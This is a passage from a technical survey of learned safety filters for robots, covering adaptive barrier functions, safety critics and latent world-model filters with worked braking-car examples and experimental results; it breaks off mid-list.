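To reduce the 50 m, the car has to brake harder or determine that its brakes are stronger than the designers assumed. *Robust Adaptive Backup Control Barrier Functions* takes the second approach for machines with unknown but constant parameters, such as mass or drag. The designer knows a range for each parameter, and the base set must be invariant under the backup for every value in these ranges. During operation, an estimator provides a current estimate of each parameter and a certified limit on the estimate's error.

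One suitable estimator separates the measurements into one equation per parameter, Y = χθ, where θ is the unknown value and χ measures how informative the machine's recent motion is. It updates the estimate θ̂ at the rate κχ(Y − χθ̂), where κ is a positive constant. The error limit ρ then shrinks according to

ρ(t) = ρ(0) exp(−κ ∫ χ² dt)

If the motion is uninformative, χ is zero and the limit does not change. The filter remains conservative but valid, so the machine does not need special manoeuvres to stay safe.

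Suppose a car's backup controller applies full braking, and the designers know only that this gives a deceleration between 4 and 8 m/s². The estimate starts at 6 with an error limit of 2, so the filter has to allow 50 m for a stop from 20 m/s. If the true value is 7, then after enough braking for the integral term κ ∫ χ² dt to reach 2, the estimate is 6.86 and the error limit is 0.27. The deceleration must therefore be at least 6.59 m/s², and the filter can allow about 30 m, compared with a true stopping distance of 28.6 m.

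For a general machine, the filter simulates the backup with the current estimates and limits how far the real path could deviate from the simulated one. It then requires the simulated path to stay far enough from failure to cover that deviation. If a parameter error changes the state's rate of change by at most e, and L limits how fast the backup's dynamics amplify differences between states, the paper's deviation bound after τ seconds is roughly

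e × (exp(Lτ) − 1)/L

This bound can be extremely pessimistic. The car has L = 1 per second, so the initial error of 2 m/s² gives a bound of 295 m after 5 seconds, although the actual difference in distance is at most 25 m. Even the final error of 0.27 m/s² gives a bound of 40 m. The paper notes that designers can use tighter bounds if they know more about the dynamics, and for a simple car they could calculate the stopping distance directly.

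The unknown parameters can also multiply the action, for example when a heavier drone accelerates less for the same thrust. The method then adds variables to the quadratic program to cover the worst case. The program can still have no solution, because the tightened safe set isn't necessarily control-invariant. If so, the filter can switch to the backup, which keeps the system in the true recoverable set even though the set's exact boundary is unknown.

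In the simulated example, a drone with six unknown parameters is about 59% heavier than in its nominal model and has to place a payload near a wall without dropping below a minimum height. A standard filter using the nominal model intervened too late, and the drone sank below that height. The adaptive filter kept the drone safe, and the error limits shrank during the flight. The comparison doesn't include a robust filter that keeps its initial error limits, so it doesn't show how much learning the parameters improved performance.

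The guarantee also fails if a parameter changes. The error limit never grows, so if the brakes wear out after the estimator has settled, the filter keeps using the old value. An operator would have to widen the limits again whenever the machine might have changed. The estimator's formula assumes exact measurements, and noise would require a different certified bound.

### Continuing to train a critic

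A critic has no separate certified part to protect it from a bad update. Changing the network to correct its output for one state can also change its output for states it already got right, including dangerous ones.

*Learning to be Safe* (Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2020) introduced SQRL, an early method for limiting the damage from failures during training. SQRL first trains a task policy and a failure-probability critic together on an easier task or in a simulator, where failures are acceptable. The policy then learns the real task while the critic blocks actions whose estimated risk exceeds a threshold. If every sampled action is too risky, SQRL takes the one with the lowest estimated risk.

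In one test, Minitaur, a simulated four-legged robot, learned to run at 0.3 m/s and then at 0.4 m/s. While learning the faster speed, it fell about 5% of the time with SQRL and about three times as often without a critic. In a harder task, a simulated robotic hand had to rotate a cube without dropping it. SQRL dropped the cube least often of all the methods but performed worse than the unfiltered policy, because the critic was too cautious for the new task.

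Srinivasan and colleagues also compared training on Minitaur with and without updating the critic online. With updates, the robot fell less often on average in the first phase and earned clearly more reward in the second, which they attribute to a less pessimistic critic. They don't give failure counts for the second phase of this comparison, and their published procedure for that phase updates only the policy, so the comparison is weak evidence that updating a critic on the real task is safe.

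SQRL's safety theorem assumes that the critic is already exact and that the first phase covered every state and action of the second. Further training could not improve a critic that met these conditions. By default, SQRL also discounts future failures with γ = 0.7 and accepts actions that score below a threshold of 0.1. A fall that is certain to happen seven steps later scores 0.7⁷, or about 0.08, so SQRL would accept the action even with an exact critic.

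### Forgetting, changing machines and moving thresholds

SQRL trains its critic mainly on recent episodes. Data from an early, reckless policy can make a careful action look dangerous because reckless actions followed it. But as the policy improves, recent data contain fewer failures. If a robot fails once in 50,000 steps on average and the buffer holds the last 10,000, the buffer contains no failure about 82% of the time, and an estimated risk of zero then fits all the data. Nothing in the buffer keeps the critic's output high for actions the filter has been refusing, so the output may drift down until the filter accepts one.

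FAITH avoids this by keeping old failures in a large buffer. But old data can also mislead the critic if the machine changes. For example, recordings from when a car's brakes were new make the car look safer than it is once the brakes are worn, while a buffer with only recent trips may contain no emergency stops. An operator could keep the old failures and discard the old successes, but this would make the critic more pessimistic.

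Updating the critic also invalidates its margin, because every calibration in the previous section applies to one fixed critic. In one example from that section, the critic overestimated the safety value by 3 m, the fallback braked at 7 m/s², and a margin of 6.6 m was exactly enough at 20 m/s. If retraining raises the overestimate to 5 m and the margin stays the same, the filter starts braking 26.6 m from the wall. The car needs 28.6 m to stop, so it hits the wall at about 5 m/s.

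An operator can instead keep the old critic in use while training and calibrating a copy, then switch to the copy. Each calibration could be wrong, so the chance of at least one error grows with the number of updates. If 20 independent calibrations each have 95% confidence, there is a 64% chance that at least one is invalid. Frequent updates therefore require much higher confidence in each calibration.

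Changing the threshold alone changes how much risk the filter accepts. In a simulated navigation task, the SQRL agent took a long detour around two lava pits with a threshold of 0.05 and crossed the narrow bridge between them with a threshold of 0.2. Srinivasan and colleagues choose the threshold in the first phase because trying different values on the real task would be unsafe. ACoFi adjusts its threshold during operation, but its guarantee covers the critic's predictions, not actual failures.

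### A conservative prior policy with a pessimistic cost estimate

*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) combines a fixed, cautious policy with a cost estimate that improves as data accumulate. The cautious policy, called the prior, comes from a simulator or recorded data. It must keep the expected total cost within a budget b under every model of the machine that is plausible at the start.

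The method, SOOPER, learns a dynamics model from all the data so far and measures how uncertain the model is for each state and action. It then estimates the cost of taking an action and following the prior afterwards, with a penalty for uncertainty:

Q_cost(s, a) = expected discounted sum of (cost + λ × model uncertainty)

With a large enough λ, this estimate is an upper bound on the true expected cost. At step t, the task policy may act if

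cost so far + γᵗ Q_cost(s, a) < b

Suppose the budget is 10, the cost so far is 4, and there is no discount. The filter accepts an action with an estimated cost of 5, because the total stays under 10. It rejects an action with an estimated cost of 7, and the prior policy acts instead. As the model becomes more certain, the second estimate might fall below 6, and the filter would then accept that action too.

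Pessimism alone can keep the robot away from uncertain states that the best policy may pass through, so the model stays uncertain about them. SOOPER therefore adds a reward for uncertainty when it trains the task policy on trips simulated in its own model. This leads the robot towards unfamiliar states that it can still visit within the budget. Measurements there also reduce the uncertainty about nearby states, if the dynamics are smooth enough.

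In this simulated training, an episode ends as soon as the prior would take over, and the policy receives a pessimistic estimate of the return the prior would earn from there. SAILR also ends episodes at an intervention, but gives a fixed penalty instead. With SOOPER's rule, the policy learns to avoid the prior only where it can earn more without the prior.

Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the expected cost stays within the budget in every episode. They also bound the total return lost compared with the best policy that satisfies the budget. Apart from a factor for the complexity of the dynamics, this bound grows with the square root of the number of episodes, so the bound on the average loss per episode halves when the number of episodes quadruples.

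This guarantee is weaker than that of RLBUS, because a budget on expected cost can still allow occasional collisions. In exchange, SOOPER doesn't need to know the dynamics in advance, but it does need its model's uncertainty to be calibrated. The practical version estimates this uncertainty from the disagreement between several neural networks, which doesn't measure errors the networks share.

Wendl and colleagues tested SOOPER on five simulated tasks in which the dynamics differed from those used to train the prior. In all five, SOOPER's average cost stayed within the budget throughout learning, and its final performance was at least as good as that of every other method that stayed within the budget. They then used a prior from a simulator to train a real remote-controlled race car to reach a goal behind three tyres, and repeated the experiment five times. The car's measured cost stayed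 within the budget throughout training, and by the end the car earned about twice the prior's reward.

In the race car experiment, a learned estimate made a real machine less cautious while keeping its measured cost within a budget. As with RLBUS, training ran in separate episodes with a reset after each. Wendl and colleagues leave to future work both learning without resets and limits on the probability of entering particular states.

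## Safety filters that work from camera images

Most filters described so far receive the state and the constraint function g from their designers, and many also receive a model of the machine. A camera supplies none of these. A 128 by 128 pixel colour image contains 49,152 numbers, none of which is a distance or a speed. One image may be enough to estimate how far the braking car is from the wall, but estimating its speed takes at least two. Some failures, such as sweets spilling out of a bag, are obvious in an image but hard to define by positions.

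Designers can use perception software to turn the images into positions for a filter with a fixed backup controller, or they can learn a state, its dynamics and a safety value from recorded images.

### Predicted positions and a fixed backup

*Predictive Semantic Safety* (Kim, Fradi and colleagues, 2026) uses predicted positions to protect a four-legged robot from objects that are about to move. Suppose a ceiling lamp has come partly loose. The floor below it is still clear, so a filter that uses only objects' current positions lets the robot walk under the lamp.

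A vision-language model, a network that answers questions about images, receives a short video from the robot's camera and the measured motion of each object. It predicts which object is likely to move, how it will move and during what time interval, for example that a lamp will fall within the next eight seconds. A motion model then computes the lamp's path for up to 17 release times in that interval. For falling stacks and dominoes, the vision-language model predicts the objects' positions directly.

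The filter represents each object at each future time as a disc on the floor with radius

r + d + ρ

Here r is a bound on the object's size, d is the largest distance between the computed paths and their average, and ρ allows for prediction errors. The filter therefore accounts for perception errors by treating obstacles as larger. It is a backup control barrier function whose backup controller brakes the robot, and it keeps the robot in states from which braking would leave at least 5 cm between the robot and every disc.

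Kim and colleagues choose ρ by conformal calibration on 1,000 held-out trajectories. They divide each position error by the largest training error for the same prediction time, and a trajectory's score is the largest of these ratios over all listed objects and times. For each prediction time, ρ is the 951st smallest score multiplied by the largest training error for that time. If a new trajectory is exchangeable with the calibration trajectories, the discs contain all the listed objects at all the listed times with probability at least 95%. Because each score covers a whole trajectory, the chance of a miss doesn't build up from step to step as it does with a one-step bound.

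This theorem gives a calibrated rate only for the predictions. For the robot to be safe, it must also follow the filter's simplified model, which ignores its legs, and the objects must move independently of the robot. The discs don't cover any object missing from the list. Exchangeability can also fail, because the filter changes the robot's path and therefore the images its camera records.

In simulation, the robot avoided all collisions in 99.3% of 150 episodes. With the same braking backup but only the objects' present positions, without prediction, it avoided all collisions in 43.3%. Episodes in which the robot simply stopped counted as safe. In one trial, the robot started braking 2.9 seconds before the lamp came loose and later walked around the debris. Without the prediction, the lamp hit the robot.

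These rates are strong evidence that predicting events helps, but the comparison filter treated every object as stationary during a rollout, even one that was already rolling or falling. Part of the gain might come from extrapolating visible motion, which doesn't require a vision-language model. The experiment also provides almost no evidence that the calibrated term helps, since the robot was safe in 148 episodes without ρ and 149 with it.

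### A safety value learned inside a world model

Tracking positions is of little help with a soft bag of sweets, because the camera can't see the sweets inside and nobody has a good model of how they move. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, therefore learn everything the filter needs from recorded images and actions. Later papers call their method LatentSafe. It relies on a world model, a network that compresses each observation into a vector of numbers, called a latent, and predicts how the latent changes under an action. The method has five parts:

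1. **The encoder** turns the current camera image into a latent z. It also uses the latent predicted from the previous step, so z can contain information about speed that a single image lacks.
2. **The latent dynamics** predict the next latent z′ from z and an action a. They replace the simulator or the equations of motion.
3. **A failure classifier** replaces g. People label recorded images as safe or failed, and the classifier learns to output a positive number for safe latents and a negative one for failed latents.
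4. **The safety critic** learns from trajectories that the world model predicts, which researchers call imagined trajectories. Each one starts from the latent of a recorded image.
5. **The run-time filter** encodes the current image, predicts the next latent under the proposed action, and applies a value check to it, with a learned fallback policy.

For a safe latent z₊ and a failed latent z₋, the classifier's training loss is

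max{ c − g(z₊), 0 } + max{ c + g(z₋), 0 }

The positive constant c prevents the classifier from outputting zero everywhere. The critic then solves the same discounted safety equation as before, with latents in place of states. If the world model predicts several possible next latents, the critic averages their values, which can hide a risk. For example, if an action leads to a value of 1 or −0.8 with equal probability, the average is 0.1, so a filter without a margin accepts the action even though it leads to unavoidable failure half the time.

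The robot doesn't need to fail while the critic trains, but the recordings must contain failures, because the filter can only prevent outcomes that the world model can predict. Nakamura and colleagues note that even an exact solution would guarantee safety only relative to the recorded data and the learned classifier. Their practical version has no formal guarantee, and they report only measured rates.

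### From a simulated car to a bag of sweets

The first test used a simulated car that drives at a constant speed and must steer around a round obstacle. The car has only three state variables, so the exact safety value can be computed on a grid. The world model was trained on 2,000 trajectories of random steering. LatentSafe received images and the car's heading, while a comparison critic received the true state.

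LatentSafe classed 1.4% of the unsafe states as safe and 2.7% of the safe states as unsafe. The critic given the true state had error rates of 5.0% and 1.0%, respectively, so using images made the filter slightly more conservative but not more dangerous. Of 250 starting states where the exact controller could avoid the obstacle, LatentSafe's fallback avoided it from 240 and the comparison fallback from 246. When the recordings contained no right turns, LatentSafe classed states as unsafe if only a right turn could save the car.

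In the next simulation, a robot arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones without knocking either over. It could touch and tilt the red blocks, so a rule against collisions would have been too strict. In one failed run, the safety value was already negative at step 14, when the blocks began to tip, but the classifier reported a failure only at step 28, after they had fallen onto the table.

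Without a filter, the arm knocked over a red block in 36% of 50 runs, although it had been penalized for doing so in training. With LatentSafe, it knocked over the block in 20% of runs and completed the task in the other 80%. Nakamura and colleagues also used the same world model to train a critic that predicts the probability of failure, like SQRL's. With this critic and a risk threshold of 0.1, the arm failed in 28% of runs. At a threshold of 0.05, failures fell only to 22%, and the arm left the task unfinished in 70% of runs.

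The hardware test used a real robot arm and an open bag of Skittles. The training data included 1,000 random trajectories, 150 careful lifts and 150 lifts that spilled sweets. Nakamura and colleagues made the task policy reliably careless by training it on demonstrations in which people lifted the bag by its closed end, with the opening secretly sealed. This policy spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and in 4 of 15 with it. In three of those four runs, only one sweet fell out. The improvement is unlikely to be chance, but with only 15 runs, the true spill rate with the filter could plausibly be anywhere from about 8% to 55%. A careful task policy lifted the bag equally well with and without the filter.

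The filter also prevented spills when the bags were a different colour and when the table had a black cloth. It failed with some bags of M&M's, which are stiffer. Nakamura and colleagues suspect that the encoder recognized the new bags as similar, but that the latent dynamics had not learned how they move.

### Counting unfamiliar latents as failures

A world model can also predict safe outcomes for situations missing from its training data. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) gives the example of a simulated car whose recordings never show it entering a forbidden region. The world model predicted that the car would jump from inside the region to a safe place. A critic trained on such predicted trajectories learns that entering the region is harmless.

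Their filter is UNISafe, the method mentioned earlier that adds unfamiliar situations to the failure set. To recognize them, it trains several networks to predict the next latent, each as a probability distribution, and measures their disagreement as

u = H(average of the distributions) − average of H(each distribution)

H is an entropy, which measures how spread out a distribution is. If all the networks predict the same wide range of outcomes, the two terms are equal and u is zero, because the outcome is random but familiar. If each network confidently predicts something different, u is large. The filter then replaces g with

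min{ g(z), κ(u_max − u) }

where κ is a positive constant. The result is negative if the latent looks like a failure or if u exceeds the threshold u_max. Because the critic learns from this combined function, the fallback also steers the robot away from unfamiliar situations before it reaches them.

Conformal calibration sets the threshold u_max using only familiar trajectories, because no representative sample of unfamiliar ones is available. It therefore limits how often the filter raises false alarms on familiar data, but not how many hazards it misses. In a test where the car's recordings contained no failures, the resulting filter detected 95% of unsafe states. Raising the threshold by 0.3 reduced this to 43%.

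Seo and colleagues then tested UNISafe on a simulated arm that had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without dropping the top one. The table shows the rates measured over 1,000 starting positions.

| Filter | Success | Failure | Unfinished | Actions replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| LatentSafe | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
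| UNISafe, using total uncertainty | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

UNISafe had a third fewer failures than LatentSafe and slightly more successes, but it replaced about five times as many actions. The version in the last row, which counts random outcomes as well as unfamiliar ones, had slightly fewer failures than UNISafe but left many more tasks unfinished. On a real robot arm playing Jenga, UNISafe prevented more of the 50 replayed tower collapses than LatentSafe did.

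### When the predictors agree on a wrong answer

Disagreement is a useful warning only if the networks disagree when they are wrong. Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, tested this with a simulated car that travels 1.5 times as fast inside a slippery zone, which was absent from the training data. UNISafe's networks all predicted the normal speed, so their disagreement was as low inside the zone as outside, and the car hit an obstacle. ACoFi, the filter that adapts its margin to the critic's errors, also failed. Its critic was trained on the same wrong dynamics and remained consistent with them, so the recorded error stayed at zero for several steps after the car entered the zone.

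Cao and Bansal instead measure the world model's error directly. After each action, their filter computes the distance between the latent the model predicted and the latent the encoder produces from the new image. It chooses a radius q from the distances recorded so far, using the same adaptive rule as ACoFi. It then searches all latents within q of the next predicted latent for the one with the lowest safety value, and accepts the action only if that value exceeds the margin. In the slippery zone, the distances rose immediately, the radius grew, and the fallback steered the car away in time.

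The radius has an upper limit q_max, calibrated on recorded trajectories, because a very large one would include latents that correspond to no possible situation. If a new trajectory is exchangeable with those recordings, then with probability at least 1 − α_cal the share of steps on which the error exceeds the radius is at most

α + α_traj + (max{α, 1 − α} + λ)/(Tλ)

Here T is the number of steps, α is the target rate, λ is the learning rate, and α_traj is the share of steps that may exceed q_max. With the settings for a simulated robot arm, the bound after 1,000 steps is 31.7% and holds with probability 95%. With the settings for the real arm, the bound after ten seconds is 56% and holds with probability only 75%. The bound is proven but loose, and it applies to prediction errors, not to the rate of failures. Cao and Bansal acknowledge that a filter's rescue manoeuvres can break exchangeability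 if the calibration recordings contain no such manoeuvres.

In simulation, a robot arm had to put a globe on a shelf without toppling a vase. Under normal conditions, the new filter had the fewest failures. When Cao and Bansal delayed the images or changed the model's time step, the new filter had the highest success rate. UNISafe had fewer failures but often stalled. A real arm then replayed recorded attempts to throw a tomato into a bin with a dustpan. With delayed images, the new filter rescued twice as many failed throws as the best of the other filters. Replays make the comparison fair, but they don't show whether a task policy could continue after a rescue.

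The method reacts only to errors that have already occurred, so its warning would come too late if the slippery zone began right in front of an obstacle. The search also roughly doubles the computing time, to 40 milliseconds per step, which still fits the real arm's rate of 15 steps per second.

### Correcting actions smoothly

All these filters switch to the fallback when the value check fails. With the bag of sweets, the fallback may prevent a spill by refusing to lift the bag, so the robot never completes its task. Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, look for a small correction instead. With m as the margin, their LatentCBF chooses the action closest to the proposed one that satisfies

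Q(z, a) − m ≥ α(Q(z, safest action) − m)

where α lies between 0 and 1. If the safest action has a value of 0.45, the margin is 0.05 and α is 0.85, the filter accepts any action with a value of at least 0.39.

This requires a critic that can rank actions well before a failure, which a failure classifier makes difficult. Suppose g is 1 for every image of the braking car before a crash and −1 afterwards. At 20 m/s, the undiscounted safety value is then 1 at both 26 m and 200 m from the wall, and −1 at 24 m. The filter therefore gets no warning that the car is approaching danger until it is almost too late to stop.

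Nakamura and colleagues prove a bound on how steeply the discounted safety value can change. If L_g is the largest slope of g, and the dynamics increase the distance between two neighbouring states by at most a factor L_f per step, the slope of V is at most

L_g × max{ 1, (1 − γ)/(1 − γL_f) }

The theorem shows that V is smooth if g is smooth and γL_f is below 1. The second condition is restrictive. For the braking car with ten steps a second, L_f is about 1.05 with the state measured in metres and metres per second, so the theorem applies only if the discount factor γ is below about 0.95.

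LatentCBF makes g smoother without extra labels by penalizing the classifier when its slope along straight lines between safe and failed latents departs from a chosen value. It also trains the critic on equal shares of data from the fallback and from a task policy, because a critic trained only on the fallback's cautious behaviour is inaccurate for the actions a task policy proposes. The drawback is that the filter then depends partly on the choice of task policy.

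In a simulated driving task, the smoother g reduced the average size of the corrections by 45% compared with switching based on the same critic, though that switching filter made unusually large corrections. The reduction was 27% compared with switching based on an ordinary classifier. All the filters kept the car safe in at least 97% of 100 runs, compared with 41% without a filter.

The hardware test again used the bag of sweets, with 20 runs from each of three starting positions.

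| Filter | Spilled | Stalled | Lifted safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 0% | 38% |
| Switching | 0% | 62% | 38% |
| LatentCBF without the slope penalty | 0% | 62% | 38% |
| LatentCBF | 0% | 20% | 80% |

LatentCBF doubled the success rate without causing a spill in 60 runs, though this result is consistent with a true spill rate of up to about 5%. The third row shows that the slope penalty was essential. The theorem doesn't add a safety guarantee, because it concerns only the steepness of V.

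The filter finds its correction by testing thousands of sampled actions. The critic can evaluate 7,600 of them in about 10 milliseconds because it takes the action as an input. Predicting the next latent with the world model would take over 100 milliseconds for 30 actions.

### A constraint given as an image

A failure classifier learns one definition of failure, so changing it requires new labels and a new critic. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) lets the user specify the constraint with an image while the robot is in use. For example, a person can show a table-sweeping robot an image of objects lying where they must not go.

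AnySafe trains a small network, the projector, to map latents to vectors that are similar when the situations are similar in ways that matter for safety. For the sweeping robot, the vectors should be similar when the objects lie in similar places. The critic receives the current latent and the latent of the constraint image, and predicts how similar the robot's situation will become to the one in the constraint image if the robot avoids that situation as well as possible. During training, random images from the recordings serve as constraints. At run time, the filter accepts an action if the predicted similarity stays below a threshold.

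Conformal calibration sets this threshold from pairs of images that show the same failure by the user's standards. At a level of 10%, at least 90% of new pairs of this kind count as failures, if they are exchangeable with the calibration pairs. The user can change the level without retraining. The guarantee covers how often the similarity measure recognizes failures. It does not cover the critic's predictions, so it does not guarantee how often the filter prevents failures.

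In a simulated driving task, AnySafe's fallback avoided the obstacle from 92% of the states where this was possible, compared with 91% for a filter trained for one fixed obstacle. Their F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, were also close (0.971 and 0.980). However, AnySafe classed 8.2% of unsafe states as safe, twice as many as the fixed filter. A fixed filter that used the similarity measure had nearly the same error rate, 8.0%, so the increase seems to come from replacing the classifier with this measure rather than from making the constraint adjustable.

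Agrawal and colleagues compared AnySafe with three fixed filters on a real robot arm that swept chocolates across a table. Each fixed filter was trained for a different forbidden region. AnySafe had a higher success rate, and it also detected a forbidden region between two of the trained ones, which all three fixed filters missed. It has so far worked only with constraint images like those in its training data, and the projector needs labels for the objects' positions.

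### Choosing the vision model

LatentSafe trained its encoder from scratch in simulation, but on the real arm it used DINOv2, a vision model pretrained on a large set of general images. LatentCBF used the newer DINOv3 for the same task. Pretraining isn't always necessary, since Cao and Bansal trained a world model for the tomato task on only 500 trajectories. These studies also differ in their tasks and training methods, so they don't establish which vision model is best for a safety filter.

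Pretrained features have some limits. The M&M's test suggests that they can help a filter cope with a new colour but not with new physical behaviour. In the sweeping task, AnySafe was ineffective when it compared DINOv2's features directly, because images with similar features may not be similarly safe. Pretrained latents can also be large. LatentSafe's had 98,304 numbers on the real arm, compared with 544 in simulation.

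Extracting only the features that define a failure can make a filter worse, because a filter can distinguish only what the encoder keeps, as Mootz and colleagues point out. When Agrawal and colleagues gave AnySafe's critic and fallback only the projected vectors in the driving task, the fallback's success rate fell from 92% to 50%. The projector had kept the car's position, which determines whether the car has hit the obstacle, but lost its heading, which the fallback needs to steer away.

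## What an image encoder discards and what other sensors add

AnySafe's fallback steered badly after the projector discarded the car's heading, because later parts of a filter cannot recover information that an encoder leaves out. A latent filter evaluates each action using only the action and the latent. If two situations have the same latent, the filter makes the same decision about an action in both, even if the action is safe in one and unsafe in the other.

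Suppose the braking car has a camera and is 34 m from the wall at 20 m/s. The task policy proposes to coast for a tenth of a second, which leaves 32 m. On a dry road, full braking at 8 m/s² then stops the car in 25 m. On a wet road, where the car can brake at only 6 m/s², it needs 33.3 m and hits the wall. If the encoder discards the shine of the wet road, both situations have the same latent. The filter then either accepts the action on both roads and the car crashes on the wet one, or rejects it on both and the car brakes too early on the dry one.

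Mootz and colleagues prove that any filter using only the latent and the action is wrong in at least one of two such situations. Moving the threshold only changes which error it makes, and a more accurate critic doesn't help because its inputs are identical in both situations. UNISafe's warning signal has the same limitation because Seo and colleagues also compute it from the latent and the action.

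A filter that remembers earlier latents can sometimes recover what the encoder discards. If an encoder keeps the car's distance but drops its speed, a slow car and a fast one may share a latent at one moment, but their distances differ a tenth of a second later. The wet road is harder to detect this way because a car at a steady speed moves the same way on wet and dry surfaces. The difference appears only when the car brakes, which may be too late.

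### Missing from the image or lost in the encoder

Worn brake pads don't appear in a picture of the road. Two cars with different brakes can therefore record identical images, and every encoder maps identical images to the same latent. Only another source of information, such as a brake test, can distinguish the two cars. The shine of a wet road does appear in the image, so if one encoder discards it, another could keep it.

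Encoders lose such details because their training doesn't require them. *Latent Safety Filters* (Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian, 2026) points out that an encoder trained to reconstruct images, or to ignore superficial changes to them as DINOv2 is, doesn't have to keep what matters for safety.

One remedy is to train the encoder on the safety task. *Designing Latent Safety Filters using Pre-Trained Vision Models* (Tabbara, Yang et al., 2025) compared five pretrained encoders in four simulated environments. Fine-tuning them while training the safety critic substantially improved collision avoidance. An encoder trained from scratch for the task could match or surpass the pretrained ones that weren't fine-tuned. But fine-tuning changes the latents, so the filter can no longer use a world model trained on the old ones to predict the result of an action.

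### Two margins for a guarantee on latents

A filter can still have a guarantee when states share a latent, if the designer can limit how much safety varies among them.

Lutkus, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Representations for Control Design with Provable Stability and Safety Guarantees*, study barrier functions that take a latent as input. Let φ(z) be such a function, and suppose that the controller keeps its rate of change at or above −αφ according to the latent model. The model has errors, so let γ be the largest difference between the latent's true velocity and the predicted one, and let L be the steepest slope of φ. On the real system, the controller then only ensures that

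dφ/dt ≥ −αφ − Lγ

When φ falls to −Lγ/α, the right-hand side is zero, so φ can't fall any further. The model error therefore requires a margin of Lγ/α. For example, L = 0.5, γ = 0.8 and α = 4 give a margin of 0.1.

Lutkus and colleagues also require that no unsafe state be encoded to a latent where φ ≥ −Lγ/α. One unsafe state therefore rules out its latent and every safe state that shares it. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026) instead handles model error by training a latent safety filter against disturbances added to the predicted latents. This filter must also treat all states that share a latent the same way.

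Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian measure the cost of shared latents with a second margin. They call the set of states with the same latent a fiber. For each latent z, they choose a reference state x_z on its fiber and define the fiber defect as

D(z) = the largest value of g(x_z) − g(x) over all reachable states x with latent z

Suppose φ(z) is never higher than g(x_z). Then g(x) is at least g(x_z) − D(z), which is at least φ(z) − D(z). Since φ never falls below −Lγ/α,

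g(x) ≥ −(Lγ/α + D_max)

where D_max is the largest fiber defect. This bound is negative, so it still allows a failure. To rule failure out, the designer has to subtract both margins from the barrier and check that the controller can enforce the stricter version.

The second margin differs from an allowance for noisy sensors because a sharper camera doesn't shrink the fiber defect if the encoder still drops the same detail. *Output Feedback Backup Control Barrier Functions* allows for sensor noise by subtracting a bound on the state-estimation error from g along the backup's simulated path, and a better sensor can shrink that bound.

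### When no margin is large enough

The required size of the second margin depends on how the hidden part of the state changes over time. In an example from *Latent Safety Filters*, the encoder keeps the quantity x and drops y. The constraint function is g = 1 − x − 0.5y, and y changes at the rate x − ay. The barrier 1 − x does not depend on y.

In this example, x stays at 0.5, so the barrier also stays at 0.5. The starting value of y can be anywhere between −0.5 and 0.8. With a = 0.8, y never exceeds 0.8. If the reference state has y = 0, the fiber defect is 0.4, and g is always at least 0.1. With a = 0.5, y approaches 1 and g approaches zero. If a is negative, y can grow and g can fall without limit while the barrier stays at 0.5, so no finite margin is large enough.

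A cart that balances a pole shows the same problem. The cart must stay within 2 m of the centre of its track, but the encoder keeps only the pole's angle and its rate of change. Without friction, the pole's motion doesn't depend on where the cart is, so the latent model can be exact. Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian simulated two runs with the same initial pole angle. One cart started at rest in the centre, and the other started 1.5 m away at 0.5 m/s. The latents and actions were identical throughout, but the first cart left the track after 9.0 seconds and the second left at the opposite end after 1.8 seconds. Even a monitor that stored every latent and action could not have told the two runs apart.

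For linear systems, a finite margin is provably enough if g doesn't depend on any hidden quantity that grows by itself. If it does, no guarantee is possible except in some special cases. A designer who knows the equations can check this before training.

They also trained 60 small encoders that compress the cart's four state variables into two numbers. Half had an extra training term that rewarded keeping the cart's position recoverable from the latent. This term reduced the median estimated fiber defect from 0.80 to 0.03, but the average model error was higher with it (1.29 against 0.96). With α = 4, the estimated margins would allow a guarantee in some states for 29 of the 30 encoders with the term, and in no states for any of the 29 usable encoders without it.

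A small model error is therefore weak evidence that a latent is good enough for safety. The test compares possible guarantees rather than crashes, because 59 of the 60 encoders kept the cart on the track. The margins are estimates from sampled runs, and the encoders received the exact state instead of images.

### Overlap between safe actions and hazards

Computing the fiber defect requires the true state and a numerical g, which a robot with a camera usually lacks. Mootz and colleagues instead measure an overlap from recorded transitions. They label each transition safe if the backup can still recover and a hazard if it can't. They group transitions with similar latents and actions into cells, because two images almost never produce exactly the same latent. The overlap is the share of safe transitions whose cell also contains a hazard.

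Suppose the recordings contain 100 safe transitions and 20 hazards, in four cells:

| Cell | Safe transitions | Hazards |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 0 |
| B | 30 | 1 |
| C | 15 | 4 |
| D | 5 | 15 |

Cells B, C and D contain hazards, so the overlap is (30 + 15 + 5)/100, or 50%.

The overlap is a lower bound on the fraction of safe transitions refused by any filter that makes one decision per cell and accepts no recorded hazard. Let cell j contain a_j safe transitions and b_j hazards. The filter must refuse every cell with b_j ≥ 1, including the safe transitions in it. The sum of a_j over these cells, divided by the total number of safe transitions, is the overlap. A filter that refuses only these cells reaches the bound.

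In the example, the filter must refuse 30 safe transitions because of the single hazard in cell B. If the filter is allowed to accept one hazard in 20, it can accept cell B and refuse only 20% of the safe transitions. An encoder that moved this hazard to cell D would also reduce the refusals to 20%, and the filter would not accept any hazards.

The overlap depends on the size of the cells, ranging from zero if every transition has its own cell to 100% if one cell contains them all. It is therefore useful only for comparing latents with similarly fine cells. The bound also doesn't apply to a trained classifier, which can separate safe actions from hazards within a cell.

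### Three latents in a maze

Mootz and colleagues tested the measure on a simulated ball that a planner steers through a U-shaped maze. In each episode, a block is placed at random. The encoders receive two consecutive camera images and the ball's position and velocity, but only the images show the block. The filter checks five pushes at a time and brakes the ball if it rejects them. The pushes count as hazardous if the ball collides during them or while braking afterwards.

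They compared three ways to use the safety labels:

- The planner latent comes from a world model trained without the labels, and only the classifier on top of it learns from them.
- The jointly trained latent comes from a world model that also learns to predict the labels.
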